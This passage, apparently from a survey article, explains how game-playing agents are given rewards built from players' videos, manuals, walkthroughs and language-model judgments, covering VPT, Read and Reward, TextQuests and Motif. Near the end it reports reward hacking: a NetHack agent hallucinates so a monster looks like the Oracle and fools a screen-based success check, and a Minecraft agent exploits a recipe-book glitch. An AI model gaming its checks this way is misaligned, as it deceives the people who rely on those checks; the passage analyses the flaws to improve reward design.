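After further training on about 3,000 hours of video, made up of the first five minutes of videos with labels such as "episode 1" or "new world", the agent made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as before but showed no new skills. Further training on 420 hours of contractors building a simple house led it to make 213 times as many crafting tables as before, as well as wooden and stone tools. Some of the difference may be because the contractors' recordings had exact key labels and came from the same version of the game as the test.

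### A penalty for departing from the record

Baker and colleagues then gave the agent ten minutes in a new world to make a diamond pickaxe. They worked backward from the pickaxe and assigned a reward to each item along the way. The game requires most of these items, but the group also rewarded coal and torches because people find them useful. Coal and torches together could earn a reward of up to 4, as much as the iron pickaxe. The agent rarely placed the torches or smelted with the coal, so part of its reward came from items it hardly used.

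The group also added a term to the training loss that penalizes the agent for departing from the policy it had learned by imitation:

L_penalty = ρ × [p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + …]

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the imitating policy's probabilities for each action, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the current agent's. This has a similar effect to a reward, though it is not strictly one. The agent will pass up some reward for items to stay close to what players do.

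Suppose the imitating policy eats 1 percent of the time in some situation, and the best policy would eat half the time. Switching from the first to the second makes the sum in brackets 0.64. If players' habits already matched the best policy, the sum would be zero. An agent can therefore be penalized for a good behavior because the videos leave it out, even though no one decided to discourage it.

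The group started the coefficient ρ at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each of about 4,000 training rounds, so it ended near 0.03. They had found that a high ρ kept the agent from pursuing the reward properly, while a low one failed to preserve its skills. The table shows how far agents got from different starting points, with one training run each.

| Starting policy | Penalty | Items the agent learned to get |
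|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Some sticks, but no reliable supply of logs |
| Imitation of all 70,000 hours | Yes | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces |
| The same, then early-game videos | Yes | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| The same, then early-game videos | No | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

Human players with the same goal got an iron pickaxe 57 percent of the time, diamonds 15 percent and a diamond pickaxe 12 percent.

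The last two rows differ mainly in the penalty, but Baker and colleagues also lowered the learning rate for the agent without it, because that agent did worse at the usual rate. They think that without the penalty, the agent forgot skills before it could learn that they led to reward. For example, an agent still learning to chop wood gets no reward for knowing how to use a furnace. The penalty preserves such skills, but only if players showed them in the videos.

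### MineCLIP goals in STEVE-1

Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues combined VPT with MineCLIP in *STEVE-1*, but did not use MineCLIP's score as a reward. They took recordings of play, picked a later moment in each, and gave the agent MineCLIP's embedding of the 16 frames at that moment as its goal. The agent learned to predict the actions that led to it. To let the agent follow written instructions, they trained another model to turn a sentence into the same kind of embedding.

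The agent often ignored the goal and fell back on VPT's habits. The group's remedy was to score each action a by

log π(a | goal) + λ log [π(a | goal) / π(a)]

where π(a) is the agent's probability for the action without any goal. This ratio resembles the one in the ideal contrastive score, and it reduces the effect of frequency in much the same way. Suppose the agent walks 80 percent of the time without a goal and 70 percent of the time when the goal is to chop wood, while its chopping rises from 5 to 15 percent. With λ = 5, the relative weights are 0.7 × 0.875⁵ = 0.36 for walking and 0.15 × 3⁵ = 36 for chopping, so it nearly always chops. In the experiments, values of λ between 5 and 7 worked best, and the agent collected up to 15 times as much wood as with λ = 0. The skill had been there all along, but commoner habits had hidden it.

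### Recent agents trained on gameplay video

Magne and colleagues trained NitroGen on videos that show a picture of the player's controller with the pressed buttons highlighted, so a program can read the actions directly. They note that speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, were the main early users of such displays, but that casual players now use them too. They collected 71,000 hours of video from 818 creators. The videos average 1 hour and 50 minutes, so they are probably whole sessions more often than highlights.

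Like VPT, the agent did nothing too often. Magne and colleagues responded by keeping only stretches in which the player was pressing something at least half the time, which removed 45 percent of the footage.

Action role-playing games make up 35 percent of the remaining hours and platform games 18 percent. Magne and colleagues tested whether this training helped with an action role-playing game they had held out, giving the agent 30 hours of play from it. Compared with an agent trained only on those 30 hours, it succeeded 52 percent more often in combat, 25 percent more often in navigation and 5 percent more often in tasks specific to that game. This fits the idea that agents learn best what the footage shows most, but tasks specific to one game would be hard to learn from any collection of other games. The researchers warn that the bias toward action games may limit the agent in strategy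 and simulation games.

*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance, describes an agent trained on more than 20,000 hours of play. Some of that play came from people paid to say what they were thinking at least three times a minute. Some of them stopped playing while they talked, so much of their reasoning was paired with no action in the recordings. Asking players to narrate can fill gaps in a recording, but it can also change how they play.

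In these recordings, more than 90 percent of actions repeated the previous one, and the agent tended to press common keys, such as the one for walking forward, whatever was on the screen. The ByteDance team objected to VPT's deletion of idle frames because waiting is sometimes necessary. Instead, they halved an action's weight each time it was repeated, so holding a key or waiting for 20 steps counts about as much as two separate presses. They also randomly changed which key did what and listed the current keys in the prompt, so the agent couldn't rely on the most common ones.

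Some newer projects use players' recordings only as a starting point or not at all. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Player-1*, say that demonstrations cover too few of the changing situations in a game. They trained an agent on 6,044 curated recordings and then used reinforcement learning in synthetic environments, which improved it substantially. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) replaces new human recordings with scripted experts playing automatically generated games. This avoids the selection bias in what players publish, but the agent's experience depends on which games the system generates and how the scripts play them.

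### Why use a recorded path at all

An agent that never gets a reward can't learn to improve on anyone's route. With VPT's controls, collecting a log takes 60 consecutive steps of attacking a tree. An agent with a 50% chance of attacking at each step would manage this about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. Baker and colleagues' randomly initialized agent was offered a reward for each log up to the eighth, but it never learned to collect them reliably. Rewarding each step wasn't enough, because the agent also needed players' habits to reach the first one.

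For an agent that is just starting to learn, a route with an unnecessary ladder is much better than no route. Rewarding the agent for climbing that ladder becomes a problem once it can finish the level and might find a faster way. A designer can then phase out the reward for retracing, as Baker and colleagues did with their penalty, and leave only the game's own reward. This works only if the game gives more reward for the better path.

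Another option is to reward the agent for progress along the video instead of for each checkpoint. If any later checkpoint counts, and the agent receives 0.5 for every place it advances, a jump from checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 10 earns 3.5, the same total as taking the ladders. Aytar and colleagues do not report testing this. Their stricter rule has an advantage because rooms can look alike, and under the looser rule an agent could earn a large reward for entering a room that merely resembles one near the end of the video.

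## Building a reward from manuals and walkthroughs

A reward can also come from text alone. One sentence in a manual can establish that trees slow a skier down, whereas a video shows this only if it includes a crash. The designer then has to find such sentences and connect them to events in the game. In *Read and Reap the Rewards*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023) automated both steps for four Atari games with a method called Read and Reward.

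### Turning a manual into a reward

The group started with the developers' original manuals, which run to two or three pages. These were too long for their language models, so they divided each manual into pieces and ran a question-answering model on every piece. This model copies its answer from the text. It estimates how likely each word is to start or end the answer, then returns the passage with the largest value of

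p_start(first word) × p_end(last word)

The model answered four general questions, about the game's objective, how to succeed, how to score and who the enemies are. For each of the ten most important objects, it also answered what happens when the player hits it. The group chose these objects with TF-IDF, a formula that gives high scores to words that occur often in one text and rarely in others.

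A larger language model, Macaw, then received the answers along with a question such as "Should you hit a ghost if you want to win?" and scored the options Yes and No. During play, a program checked whether the box around the agent overlapped the box around another object. For each contact, the agent received

r = 5 if Macaw preferred Yes for that object, and −5 if it preferred No

in addition to the game's own reward.

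Macaw needs several answers at once because manuals leave some conclusions unstated. The manual for Skiing says in one place that obstacles slow the player down and in another that the aim is to finish quickly. Macaw has to combine the two to conclude that hitting a tree worsens the final result.

How often the author mentions an object affects this reward mainly by influencing which ten objects are chosen. A rarely mentioned object may get no question and therefore no reward, but every object on the list is worth 5 or −5, however often it is mentioned. Ten objects probably include almost everything that matters in an Atari game, but they would cover very little of NetHack, which has hundreds of monsters.

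### Results on four games

Skiing was the only game in which the system worked directly from the screen. One program located the objects and CLIP labeled them. An agent that learned with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did better with the manual than without it, and about 60 percent better than random play. It remained 50 percent behind Agent57, the strongest earlier agent, but learned from far fewer frames. Wu and colleagues give the difference in frames as more than 10 times in one passage and 1,000 times in another.

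The program that located objects sometimes merged the skier and a tree into one object, so crashes went unpenalized. Even with perfect detection, the reward would be for touching a flag, when the skier has to pass between two. If each flag has its own box, a skier who misses the gate but brushes a flag from the outside earns 5, while one who passes cleanly through the middle may earn nothing.

For Tennis, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout, the group took object positions from each game's memory. They also withheld the score until the end of each game, to imitate tasks in which only the outcome is known. The table shows the scores without and with the manual.

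| Training algorithm | Tennis | Ms. Pac-Man | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | −23 → −5 | 452 → 580 | 2 → 14 |
| PPO | −23 → −6 | 204 → 253 | 2 → 9 |
| R2D1 | −23 → −1 | 2,116 → 3,115 | 2 → 10 |
| Agent57 | −23 → 0 | 708 → 1,000 | 2 → 38 |

The A2C results are less certain than they look. Averaged over three training runs, A2C scored 455 in Ms. Pac-Man with the manual and 387 without it, and both figures had a spread of more than 60. In Breakout, A2C did worse with the manual, scoring −4.5 compared with 2.1 without it. The negative score may be a misprint, since Breakout gives points for breaking bricks and has no obvious way to go below zero.

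The Tennis scores are points won minus points lost, so none of the agents beat the game's built-in opponent on average. The reward may be partly responsible. If Macaw answered Yes for the ball, the agent received a reward of 5 each time it made contact with the ball, and a winning shot would stop these rewards by ending the rally. Scores near zero are consistent with an agent that prolongs rallies, but also with one that plays moderately well.

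When the agents received points as they earned them, the manual didn't raise their scores. Wu and colleagues report that it still made Agent57 learn faster, by a factor of 1.67 in Tennis, 2 in Ms. Pac-Man and 112 in Breakout. However, the table's caption refers to the delayed score, so these figures may not apply when points arrive immediately.

The group also replaced each official manual with the "Gameplay" section of the game's Wikipedia article, which is less than four lines long. All twelve scores in the table stayed the same. The reward uses at most ten Yes or No answers from either text, so two texts that lead to the same answers produce the same reward, even if one is more informative. Since training involves chance, the identical scores also suggest that the group used the same random seeds or the same runs for both.

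### The ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats the dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and loses a life by touching one. After Ms. Pac-Man eats an energy pill, the ghosts turn blue and she can eat them for extra points. The extracted answer to what happens when the player hits a ghost is "She gets gobbled up". Macaw's answer is therefore No, and the agent loses 5 points of reward for touching any ghost, even a blue one.

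When the score is withheld until the end of the game, the agent receives the penalty immediately but has to wait for the ghost's points. Suppose a blue ghost adds 200 points and the discount factor is 0.99. With 300 steps left in the game, the points are worth 200 × 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 9.8, which is more than the penalty. With 500 steps left, they are worth about 1.3, which is less than the penalty, so the agent does better to leave the ghost alone.

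The incentive to eat ghosts may be even weaker. According to Wu and colleagues, replacing the 5 with any value between 2 and 50 should produce the same behavior, because most training algorithms cap large rewards at a fixed value. If the cap also applies to the final score, a game of 580 points gives the agent no more reward than one of 452, so the extra points from eating a blue ghost don't increase its reward.

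Wu and colleagues describe the edible ghosts in an appendix. Their discussion of limitations notes that scores improved even though their system doesn't locate energy pills, but they don't discuss the penalty for touching a blue ghost. The improvement is evidence that the rule helps overall, since an agent that dies early gains a lot by avoiding ghosts. A stronger agent would have more to lose from the rule. Someone could measure this loss by counting the blue ghosts that agents eat with and without the manual.

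### Where information gets lost

The official manual includes the exception. The extracted answers include advice to "stay close to an energy pill before eating it, and tease the ghosts", and mention gobbling up ghosts. The information was lost later, when Macaw was asked about ghosts in general and had to give one answer for two situations.

Correcting the reward would require asking separately about blue ghosts and making the program that detects contacts recognize their color. The program records only that the agent touched a ghost, so a correct answer about blue ghosts would not change the reward by itself. Recognizing the color would not help either if the only available answer were about ghosts in general.

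In Tennis, the extracted summary keeps the official manual's advice to aim shots out of the opponent's reach. But the program only considers events in which the agent touches something, so it can't reward a well-placed shot. It can't reward breaking a brick in Breakout either, because the ball hits the brick and the agent is the paddle.

Other information is missing from the source itself, so a better summary can't recover it. The Wikipedia text contained no advice on how to succeed at Skiing, while the official manual included advice about controlling the tips of the skis.

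A designer can tell these cases apart by looking for a fact in the manual, then in the extracted answers, and finally in the list of events the program can detect. A longer or less selective manual helps only if the fact is missing from the original manual, and it would not help with the blue ghosts.

### Earlier agents that read manuals

Before Read and Reward, researchers had used manuals to guide an agent's choices while the reward still came from the game. In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014) used the strategy game Civilization II and its official manual of 2,083 sentences. At each step, their program simulated 500 short continuations of the game and used the resulting scores to learn which actions were promising. A neural network selected the manual sentence that seemed most relevant and used its words to help estimate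 each action's value.

The program won 53.7 percent of games within 100 steps, compared with 26.1 percent for the best version without text. When the words of the manual were in random order, it won 40.3 percent. So about half the improvement came from the larger network that processes text, and the other half from the manual's content.

The manual helped mainly at the start of the game. Branavan and colleagues mixed its sentences with an equal number from a newspaper and checked whether the program chose the ones about the game. It chose correctly 94.2 percent of the time in the first 25 steps and 71.8 percent over all 100 steps. They explain that the developers wrote the manual for first-time players, so it has little advice about later play. A program that stopped using the manual after 50 steps won 53.3 percent of games, almost the same as one that used it throughout.

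All versions of the program learned to build an army early and rush the opponent's cities. Even those without the manual did this, so the program didn't pick up the habit from the text. Branavan and colleagues attribute it to maximizing the score and treating each unit independently.

In *Learning to Query Internet Text for Informing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Nottingham, Pyla and colleagues (2022) let an agent decide when to consult the fan-written NetHack wiki. In custom levels, the agent carried two weapons and faced four types of monster, two of which each resisted one of the weapons. It could use a turn to look up a monster's resistances, and its reward was the number of monsters it killed. The best version attacked with the right weapon 95 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for an agent without the wiki. But it killed only slightly more monsters, 2.28 per game instead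 of 2.16, because using the wrong weapon usually didn't matter much.

### Walkthroughs in text adventures

A text adventure describes a scene in words, and the player types commands such as "open mailbox". Many have a fixed story, so a walkthrough can list every command needed to finish. This makes text adventures useful for studying what happens when an agent is rewarded for following a written route.

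In an invented game, the walkthrough lists seven commands: take the key, take the lamp, eat the sandwich, unlock the cellar, light the lamp, go down, take the jewel. An agent picks up the lamp before the key, skips the sandwich and gets the jewel. If the agent earns a reward of 1 only for following the next command on the list, it gets nothing for the lamp and 1 for the key. The next command is then "take the lamp", but the agent already has the lamp, so it earns nothing more and finishes a successful game with 1 out of 7.

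If the agent can earn the rewards in any order, its total is 6, and it loses 1 for skipping the sandwich. If the designer rewards results such as having the lamp and being in the cellar, the order no longer matters and the designer can leave out the sandwich. An agent that breaks the cellar door with an axe also gets credit for reaching the cellar. The strict rule would fail this agent, much as the ordered video checkpoints in Montezuma's Revenge would fail an agent that took a shortcut.

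A walkthrough can also be used to limit the agent's commands. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier work that gave agents only the commands needed to finish a game. This makes learning much easier, since a vocabulary of 700 words allows 240 billion four-word commands. But the restriction rules out other solutions, and making the list requires a walkthrough or a recording of an expert playing.

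Hausknecht and colleagues avoided this in Jericho, their software for connecting agents to text adventures, by using each game's own points as the reward. Their best agent chose from a list of commands that would have some effect, and it earned an average of 10.7 percent of the available points over 32 games. *Timely Machine* (2026) still uses games from Jericho and gives the model each game's maximum score as a target.

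A good route doesn't always earn points steadily. *TALES* (2025) reports what share of the maximum score an agent would have after following the supplied walkthrough for a given number of steps. In Anchorhead, the agent would have 5 percent after 50 steps and 64 percent after 500. In Balances, it would have 58.8 percent after 50 steps, and the next 50 steps would add nothing. Even when followed to the end, the Balances walkthrough earns only 98 percent of the maximum score.

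Some optional steps are worth rewarding. In the text adventure 9:05, a man wakes up and gets a call telling him to go to work, and the player can win by leaving at once. *Story Shaping* (2023) used a short story to try to make an agent behave more like a person. In the story, the narrator eats a Pop-Tart and takes a shower before work. The paper measured success by giving 2 points for each of these actions. Rewarding breakfast would be a mistake if the aim were only to win.

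With Jericho, a designer could test whether a walkthrough needs a given command by fixing the game's random events, deleting that command, and replaying the rest. If the game still ends in success, the command was unnecessary. Otherwise, that route needs it, though another solution may exist.

### Progress scores in TextQuests

In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) measured how far language models get in 25 Infocom text adventures from the 1980s. They considered the games' own points a weak measure because the designers often meant them to encourage exploration or replaying. The Witness, for example, has up to 30 endings, and a player can finish it without earning the maximum score.

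The group therefore labeled the puzzles and events that they considered necessary for finishing each game. A model's progress in one game is

P = the largest percentage of these checkpoints that it completed at any point

and the overall result is the average of P over the 25 games. Because P uses the largest percentage, a model loses nothing by returning to an earlier saved position. If a designer paid an agent for each increase in P, repeating a step would earn nothing extra, as with MineCLIP's DELTA reward. Phan and colleagues used P only for evaluation.

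P follows an optimal walkthrough more closely than the game's points do. This is a useful check, but it can't show whether P scores other routes fairly. Testing that would require scoring several successful games with different solutions and checking whether they all reach 100 percent.

Each model played once with Infocom's official hint booklets and once without them. The booklets, called InvisiClues, give increasingly direct hints for each puzzle but no complete walkthrough. Each run lasted at most 500 steps.

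| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Games finished without hints | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8% | 7.7% | 0 | 0 |

The hints and checkpoints both focus on the main puzzles, so some increase in P is unsurprising. The finished games are stronger evidence that the hints helped, since a model can't finish a game just by completing a few extra checkpoints. The models also differed in how well they used the booklets. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 made almost the same progress without hints, but the hints raised Gemini's progress by 37 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by only 15.

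With hints, GPT-5's progress rose only from 70.0 to 74.7 percent when it had 800 steps instead of 500, so lack of time doesn't explain most of the remaining failures. Even with a complete guide, models often acted as if they had picked up an item when they hadn't, or couldn't retrace their own path down a cliff.

These models are now old. *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes how Claude Opus 5, with supporting software, solved a ten-room game that the post's author had built as a private test. The game is much smaller than Infocom's, but there aren't decades of published hints for it that a model could have memorized.

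### Developers and fans

Developers usually explain a game's rules and aim, because new players need those first. Fans more often write about strategy, exceptions and the best route, for readers who already know how to play. A manual is therefore a natural source of the final reward, a wiki of the conditions attached to it, and a walkthrough of possible checkpoints.

The division is approximate. The official Ms. Pac-Man manual contains more strategy than the Wikipedia text, which volunteers wrote for readers who may never play. Infocom's booklets are official but go through the games puzzle by puzzle, much as a fan guide would. How much strategy a text contains seems to depend more on its intended reader than on whether its author worked for the developer.

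More detail also makes it harder to extract a reward. When Nottingham and colleagues used a question-answering model to list each monster's attacks from the NetHack wiki, the model sometimes included attacks of other monsters on the same page. Comparing two monsters can help a human reader choose a weapon, but a program that confuses them could reward the wrong choice.

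## Building a NetHack reward from a language model's knowledge

A designer can avoid extracting facts from a page by having a language model judge events in the game. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) showed pairs of NetHack messages to Llama 2 70B, a chat model from Meta, and trained a reward model on its choices. They did not use the NetHack wiki. Llama 2 relied on what it had learned from its training data, which probably included a lot of players' writing about the game, so we can only infer the wiki's influence. The messages came from games played by agents that the group had trained to raise the score, not from human play.

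The group asked Llama 2 about NetHack to test its knowledge of the game. Its answer covered the Amulet of Yendor, permanent death and the need to manage food. FLAN-T5 XXL, a smaller model, described NetHack as a first-person shooter. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on games, asked later models five questions about NetHack, such as what happens when you eat rotten food, and compared the answers with the wiki. It concluded that models have a lot of knowledge about NetHack but don't always act on it. A model whose answer matches the wiki may have learned it elsewhere, since forums and guides repeat the same facts.

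### From messages to a reward

In the first phase, Llama 2 labeled 500,000 pairs of observations drawn from saved games. The group had saved 100 games after every 100 million steps of the score agents' training, up to a billion steps, in each of ten training runs. They prompted Llama 2 to describe what it knew about NetHack, analyze the two messages and choose the one more likely to mean progress, or neither. They also instructed it to prefer agents that raise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs.

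In the second phase, the group trained a reward model r to reproduce these choices. For messages m₁ and m₂, its probability of preferring the first is

P₁ = exp r(m₁) / [exp r(m₁) + exp r(m₂)]

and P₂ = 1 − P₁. The loss for the pair is

L = −log P₁ if Llama 2 chose m₁, −log P₂ if it chose m₂, and −½(log P₁ + log P₂) if it chose neither

If r is 2 for "The door opens" and 0 for "It's solid stone", P₁ is 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if Llama 2 chose the door and 2.13 if it chose the stone. If it chose neither, the loss is 1.13, and training can lower it to 0.69 by making r equal for both messages.

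The ideal difference between two messages' values depends on how consistently Llama 2 chooses one message over the other, not on how often they occur. If it chooses the door message 88 percent of the time, the difference should be 2, whether the data contain ten such pairs or ten thousand. Frequency still affects how well the reward model can estimate the difference.

In the third phase, an agent played NetHack and received the reward

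R(m) = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

Here r has been rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold ε is the median value, and N(m) is the number of times that exact message has appeared in the current game. In some experiments the agent received only this reward, and in others it also received the game's own reward.

If a message has a value of 2, which is above the threshold, the agent earns 2 the first time the message appears, 2/8 = 0.25 the second time, 2/27 = 0.07 the third time and 2/64 = 0.03 the fourth time, for a total of 2.36. Endless repetition would bring the total only to 2.40, because the sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … approaches 1.202.

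The count applies to the exact text of a message, so the formula favors variety in what the game reports, however Llama 2 rates the events. "You kill the newt!" and "You kill the gecko!" are different messages, so if each kind of kill has a value of 2, killing five kinds of monster earns 10, while killing five newts earns 2.37. "You descend the stairs" is always the same message, so going down five levels also earns about as much as going down once.

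Without the count, the agents got stuck. According to Klissarov and colleagues, Llama 2 favored messages about weapons and armor, as a good player would, but the agents had no action for using these items and kept returning to them.

### What NetHack reports

NetHack shows a message on only about 10 to 20 percent of screens, and a reward like Motif's can recognize only the events that the game's developers chose to give a message. The game normally prints nothing when a hero rests to regain health, walks back to a staircase or takes a longer route around a dangerous monster. These actions can still lead to reward if they result in later messages, but the reward model can't distinguish them from any other moment without a message.

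The training pairs also contained more messages than ordinary play does. If 80 to 90 percent of screens show no message, two screens drawn at random will both lack one, and so match, 64 to 81 percent of the time. But only 5 to 10 percent of the training pairs had matching messages, so the pairs must have come from a selection with far fewer screens without messages.

### The best-paid messages

The group took messages from games it had held back from training, ranked them by the reward model's values, and published the highest and the lowest. The table sorts the highest-ranked messages.

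| What the message reports | Events on the list |
|---|---|
| Discovery | A door opening, a door giving way to a kick, a boulder moving, a hidden door, a hidden passage |
| Descent | Going down the stairs |
| Kills | A cave spider, a newt, a grid bug, a gecko |
| Other combat | Hitting a gnome lord, trading blows with a black naga hatchling, a kobold lord blocking the way |
| Upkeep | Offers to eat a rothe corpse and a sewer rat corpse |
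| Other | A dagger on the floor, 3 gold pieces, reaching experience level 3, a guard's footsteps, bumping into a wall |

An opening door ranks first in the list, followed by the boulder and the stairs. These are ordinary events, and newts and grid bugs are among the weakest monsters in the game, so the list shows that ordinary events can earn a high reward. We can't tell from it whether Llama 2 would overvalue the feats that players like to write about, because the agents that produced the messages mostly saw the early dungeon. Llama 2 therefore had little chance to compare opening a door with killing a dragon.

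NetHack prints the two offers of food before the agent answers, so the agent earns the reward even if it declines the meal. One of the lowest-ranked messages does report a meal: "This orange is delicious! You feel weak now." In NetHack, this means that the hero was fainting from hunger and is now only weak. The meal may have saved the hero's life, but someone who sees only the message would probably think the orange did harm.

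Llama 2 could make this mistake even without reporting bias in web text, because it was given only the message, which leaves out how hungry the hero was before. It could also misread a clear message. In a published example, it preferred "There is a staircase up here", on a square that also held a helmet, to "It's solid stone", partly because the staircase suggested a way to descend, even though it leads up.

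Other low-ranked messages report kicking a kitten, attacking a peaceful character and collapsing under a heavy load. The threshold sets all their values to 0, so an agent gets no direct penalty for kicking its kitten, even though Llama 2's preferences ranked that message low.

The group also noticed that Llama 2 tended to prefer longer messages. This probably has little to do with NetHack, since *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists a preference for long answers among the known biases of language models that act as judges. It also cites a test in which a rule of picking the longer of two chatbot answers matched 57 percent of people's choices, so the models may have learned some of this preference from human ratings. Length can't explain the whole ranking, since the three-word message about the door came first.

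### How the agents played

Agents that received only Motif's reward reached higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself, and agents that received both did better still. In two harder tasks, the game rewarded agents only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents with Motif's reward made considerable progress on these tasks, while agents without it never succeeded, even when they received a bonus for unfamiliar observations. On the easier task of reaching the second level, agents with that bonus eventually did better than agents with Motif's reward.

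The score-trained agents descended quickly because each new level brought points and gold, and they met dangerous monsters before they were strong enough to fight them. The agents trained only on Motif's reward descended more slowly, killed more monsters, gained more experience and survived longer. Those trained on both rewards went deep and fought better than the score-trained agents, but they died sooner than the agents trained on Motif's reward alone.

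The agent with a reward built on players' writing played more patiently than the one following the score, which counts against the simple theory that such a reward makes agents chase spectacle. But Llama 2's knowledge may not be the only reason. The reward formula also encourages agents to stay alive and not rush downward, because a longer game gives them more chances to see new messages and the count makes every descent after the first worth much less.

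A control experiment gave every message a value of 1 instead of using Llama 2's judgments. Agents trained this way didn't score significantly higher than agents trained on the game score alone. So Llama 2's preferences contributed to Motif's high scores, but we can't tell from the score how long the control agents survived. Comparing their lifespans with those of Motif's agents would show how much of the patience came from the formula.

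The results on pets are similarly ambiguous. Each hero starts with a pet, usually a kitten or a little dog. The score-trained agents killed it in 99.4 percent of games, since killing it earns points and stops it from taking later kills. Agents with only Motif's reward killed it in 33.4 percent, with a spread of 25 percentage points between runs. Klissarov and colleagues describe this as closer to human intuition. However, messages about harming a pet earn 0, not a negative reward, so these agents may have killed fewer pets simply because they had no incentive to do so.

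The quality of the games that supplied the messages hardly mattered. The group removed every pair that included a moment from a game scoring above a chosen limit, then trained new rewards and agents. With a limit of 700, which left about 100,000 pairs, the agents' scores fell only slightly. With a limit of 400, which left a few tens of thousands, performance collapsed, though this could be due to the smaller amount of data. Mediocre games were good enough because they only had to supply messages to compare, while the judgments of which messages were good came from Llama 2.

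### The Oracle case

In one standard research task, the agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle, a character who lives five to nine levels down, and no reward before that. Earlier methods had made no real progress on this task without human demonstrations. Agents given both Motif's reward and the task's reward succeeded about 30 percent of the time, though *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 40 percent.

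The agents almost never left the first level. An agent would survive there for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, then kill it and eat the corpse, which makes the agent's character hallucinate. A hallucinating character sees monsters as random creatures from elsewhere in the game. The agent then approached another monster and avoided attacking it, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent survived long enough, the monster would look like the Oracle. The success check used only what appeared on the screen, so it recorded that the agent had found the Oracle.

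Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards which produce good behavior separately can produce bad behavior together. This description understates the flaw in the task's reward. Any agent that managed to hallucinate beside a monster could have collected it, but the agents trained on that reward alone were not good enough to do so.

Motif's reward did help the agents find the trick. It favored kills and offers to eat corpses, which are two of the steps, and it trained the agents to survive long enough to meet a yellow mold. Once an agent had succeeded by chance, the task's reward was large enough to make the agent repeat the behavior. The group multiplied that reward by 10 and Motif's by 0.1, so finding the Oracle earned 500 before discounting, while a new message with a value of 2 earned 0.2.

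The main fault was in the success check, so a more complete wiki would not have prevented the failure. When the group stopped counting successes during a hallucination, agents with the same two rewards still found the real Oracle, though less often. Nothing in the case suggests that Llama 2 recommended the trick because its training data described it. It judged each message using a prompt that mentioned neither the Oracle nor the agent's task.

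The wording of the prompt affected which solution the agents found. The group wrote a second prompt with nearly the same meaning, which asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty and called the descriptions "messages". Agents trained with this version went down the dungeon and looked for the Oracle as intended. The two prompts gave similar results on the ordinary score task. Fixing the check takes one extra condition and is less risky than relying on the prompt's wording.

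Dharna and colleagues describe a similar failure in VPT, the Minecraft agent trained on players' videos. An agent could make an item appear without crafting it by selecting it in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment. The agent was rewarded even though the item was useless. Agents that had trained further on early-game videos didn't exploit this, perhaps because they had a stronger habit of crafting properly. Knowledge from players can therefore lead an agent toward a flaw in the reward or away from it, but someone still has to fix the flaw.

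### How much came from the prompt

Motif's usual prompt names killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs as ways to make progress, and messages about all three are among those with the highest rewards. Llama 2 may have learned from the web that these matter, but the prompt also supplied that information. The high rewards for messages about doors, boulders, hidden passages and food are better evidence of what the model itself contributed, since the prompt doesn't mention them. Even so, knowing that an open door leads somewhere new takes common sense more than knowledge of NetHack.

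The group also tested a prompt without these hints. Agents that received only the resulting reward still scored well, so Llama 2 could identify progress without the hints. Adding them improved the scores significantly, and changing them changed the agents' behavior. Compared with the prompt without hints, one that favored gold led agents to collect 106 percent more of it, and one that favored combat led to 150 percent more kills. A prompt that favored descent increased descents by only 17 percent, perhaps partly because of the count.

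The combat prompt moved NetHack's confirmation message for attacking the little dog toward the top of the ranking. One sentence from the researchers was enough to override whatever Llama 2 had learned about treating pets well.

Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, relied on the prompt even more. Their system, ONI, labels messages while the agent learns, so it needs no earlier collection of games. In two of its three versions, the language model labels each message as helpful or not. The prompt names killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. It also gives four labeled examples, in which killing a goblin, hearing someone count money and picking up 5 gold pieces are helpful and a closed door is neutral. So if a reward from ONI favors gold, we can't attribute this to what players have written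 on the web.

ONI's best version came close to Motif on the Oracle task and matched it on the others. When agents received no reward from the game, it did better than Motif on three of four measures of progress. ONI used Llama 3.1 8B to label about 810,000 messages over two billion steps of play.

The most telling comparison in the study used no language model to judge the messages. It converted each word into a list of numbers that reflects the contexts in which the word usually occurs, then added up the lists for each message and for the goal sentence. The reward was

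R(m) = cos(e(m), e(g)) / N(m)³

where e(m) and e(g) are the totals for the message and the goal, and cos measures how closely they point in the same direction. "You kill the newt!" scores well because the goal sentence mentions killing monsters. This method knows nothing about strategy, yet it matched or nearly matched Motif and ONI on the main tasks.

| How a message gets its value | Results |
|---|---|
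| Every message has a value of 1 | No significant gain in score, no progress toward the Oracle |
| Similarity of its words to the goal sentence | Close to Motif and ONI on the main tasks |
| Llama 2, without hints in the prompt | Good scores |
| Llama 2, with kills, gold and descent in the prompt | Significantly better scores than without the hints |

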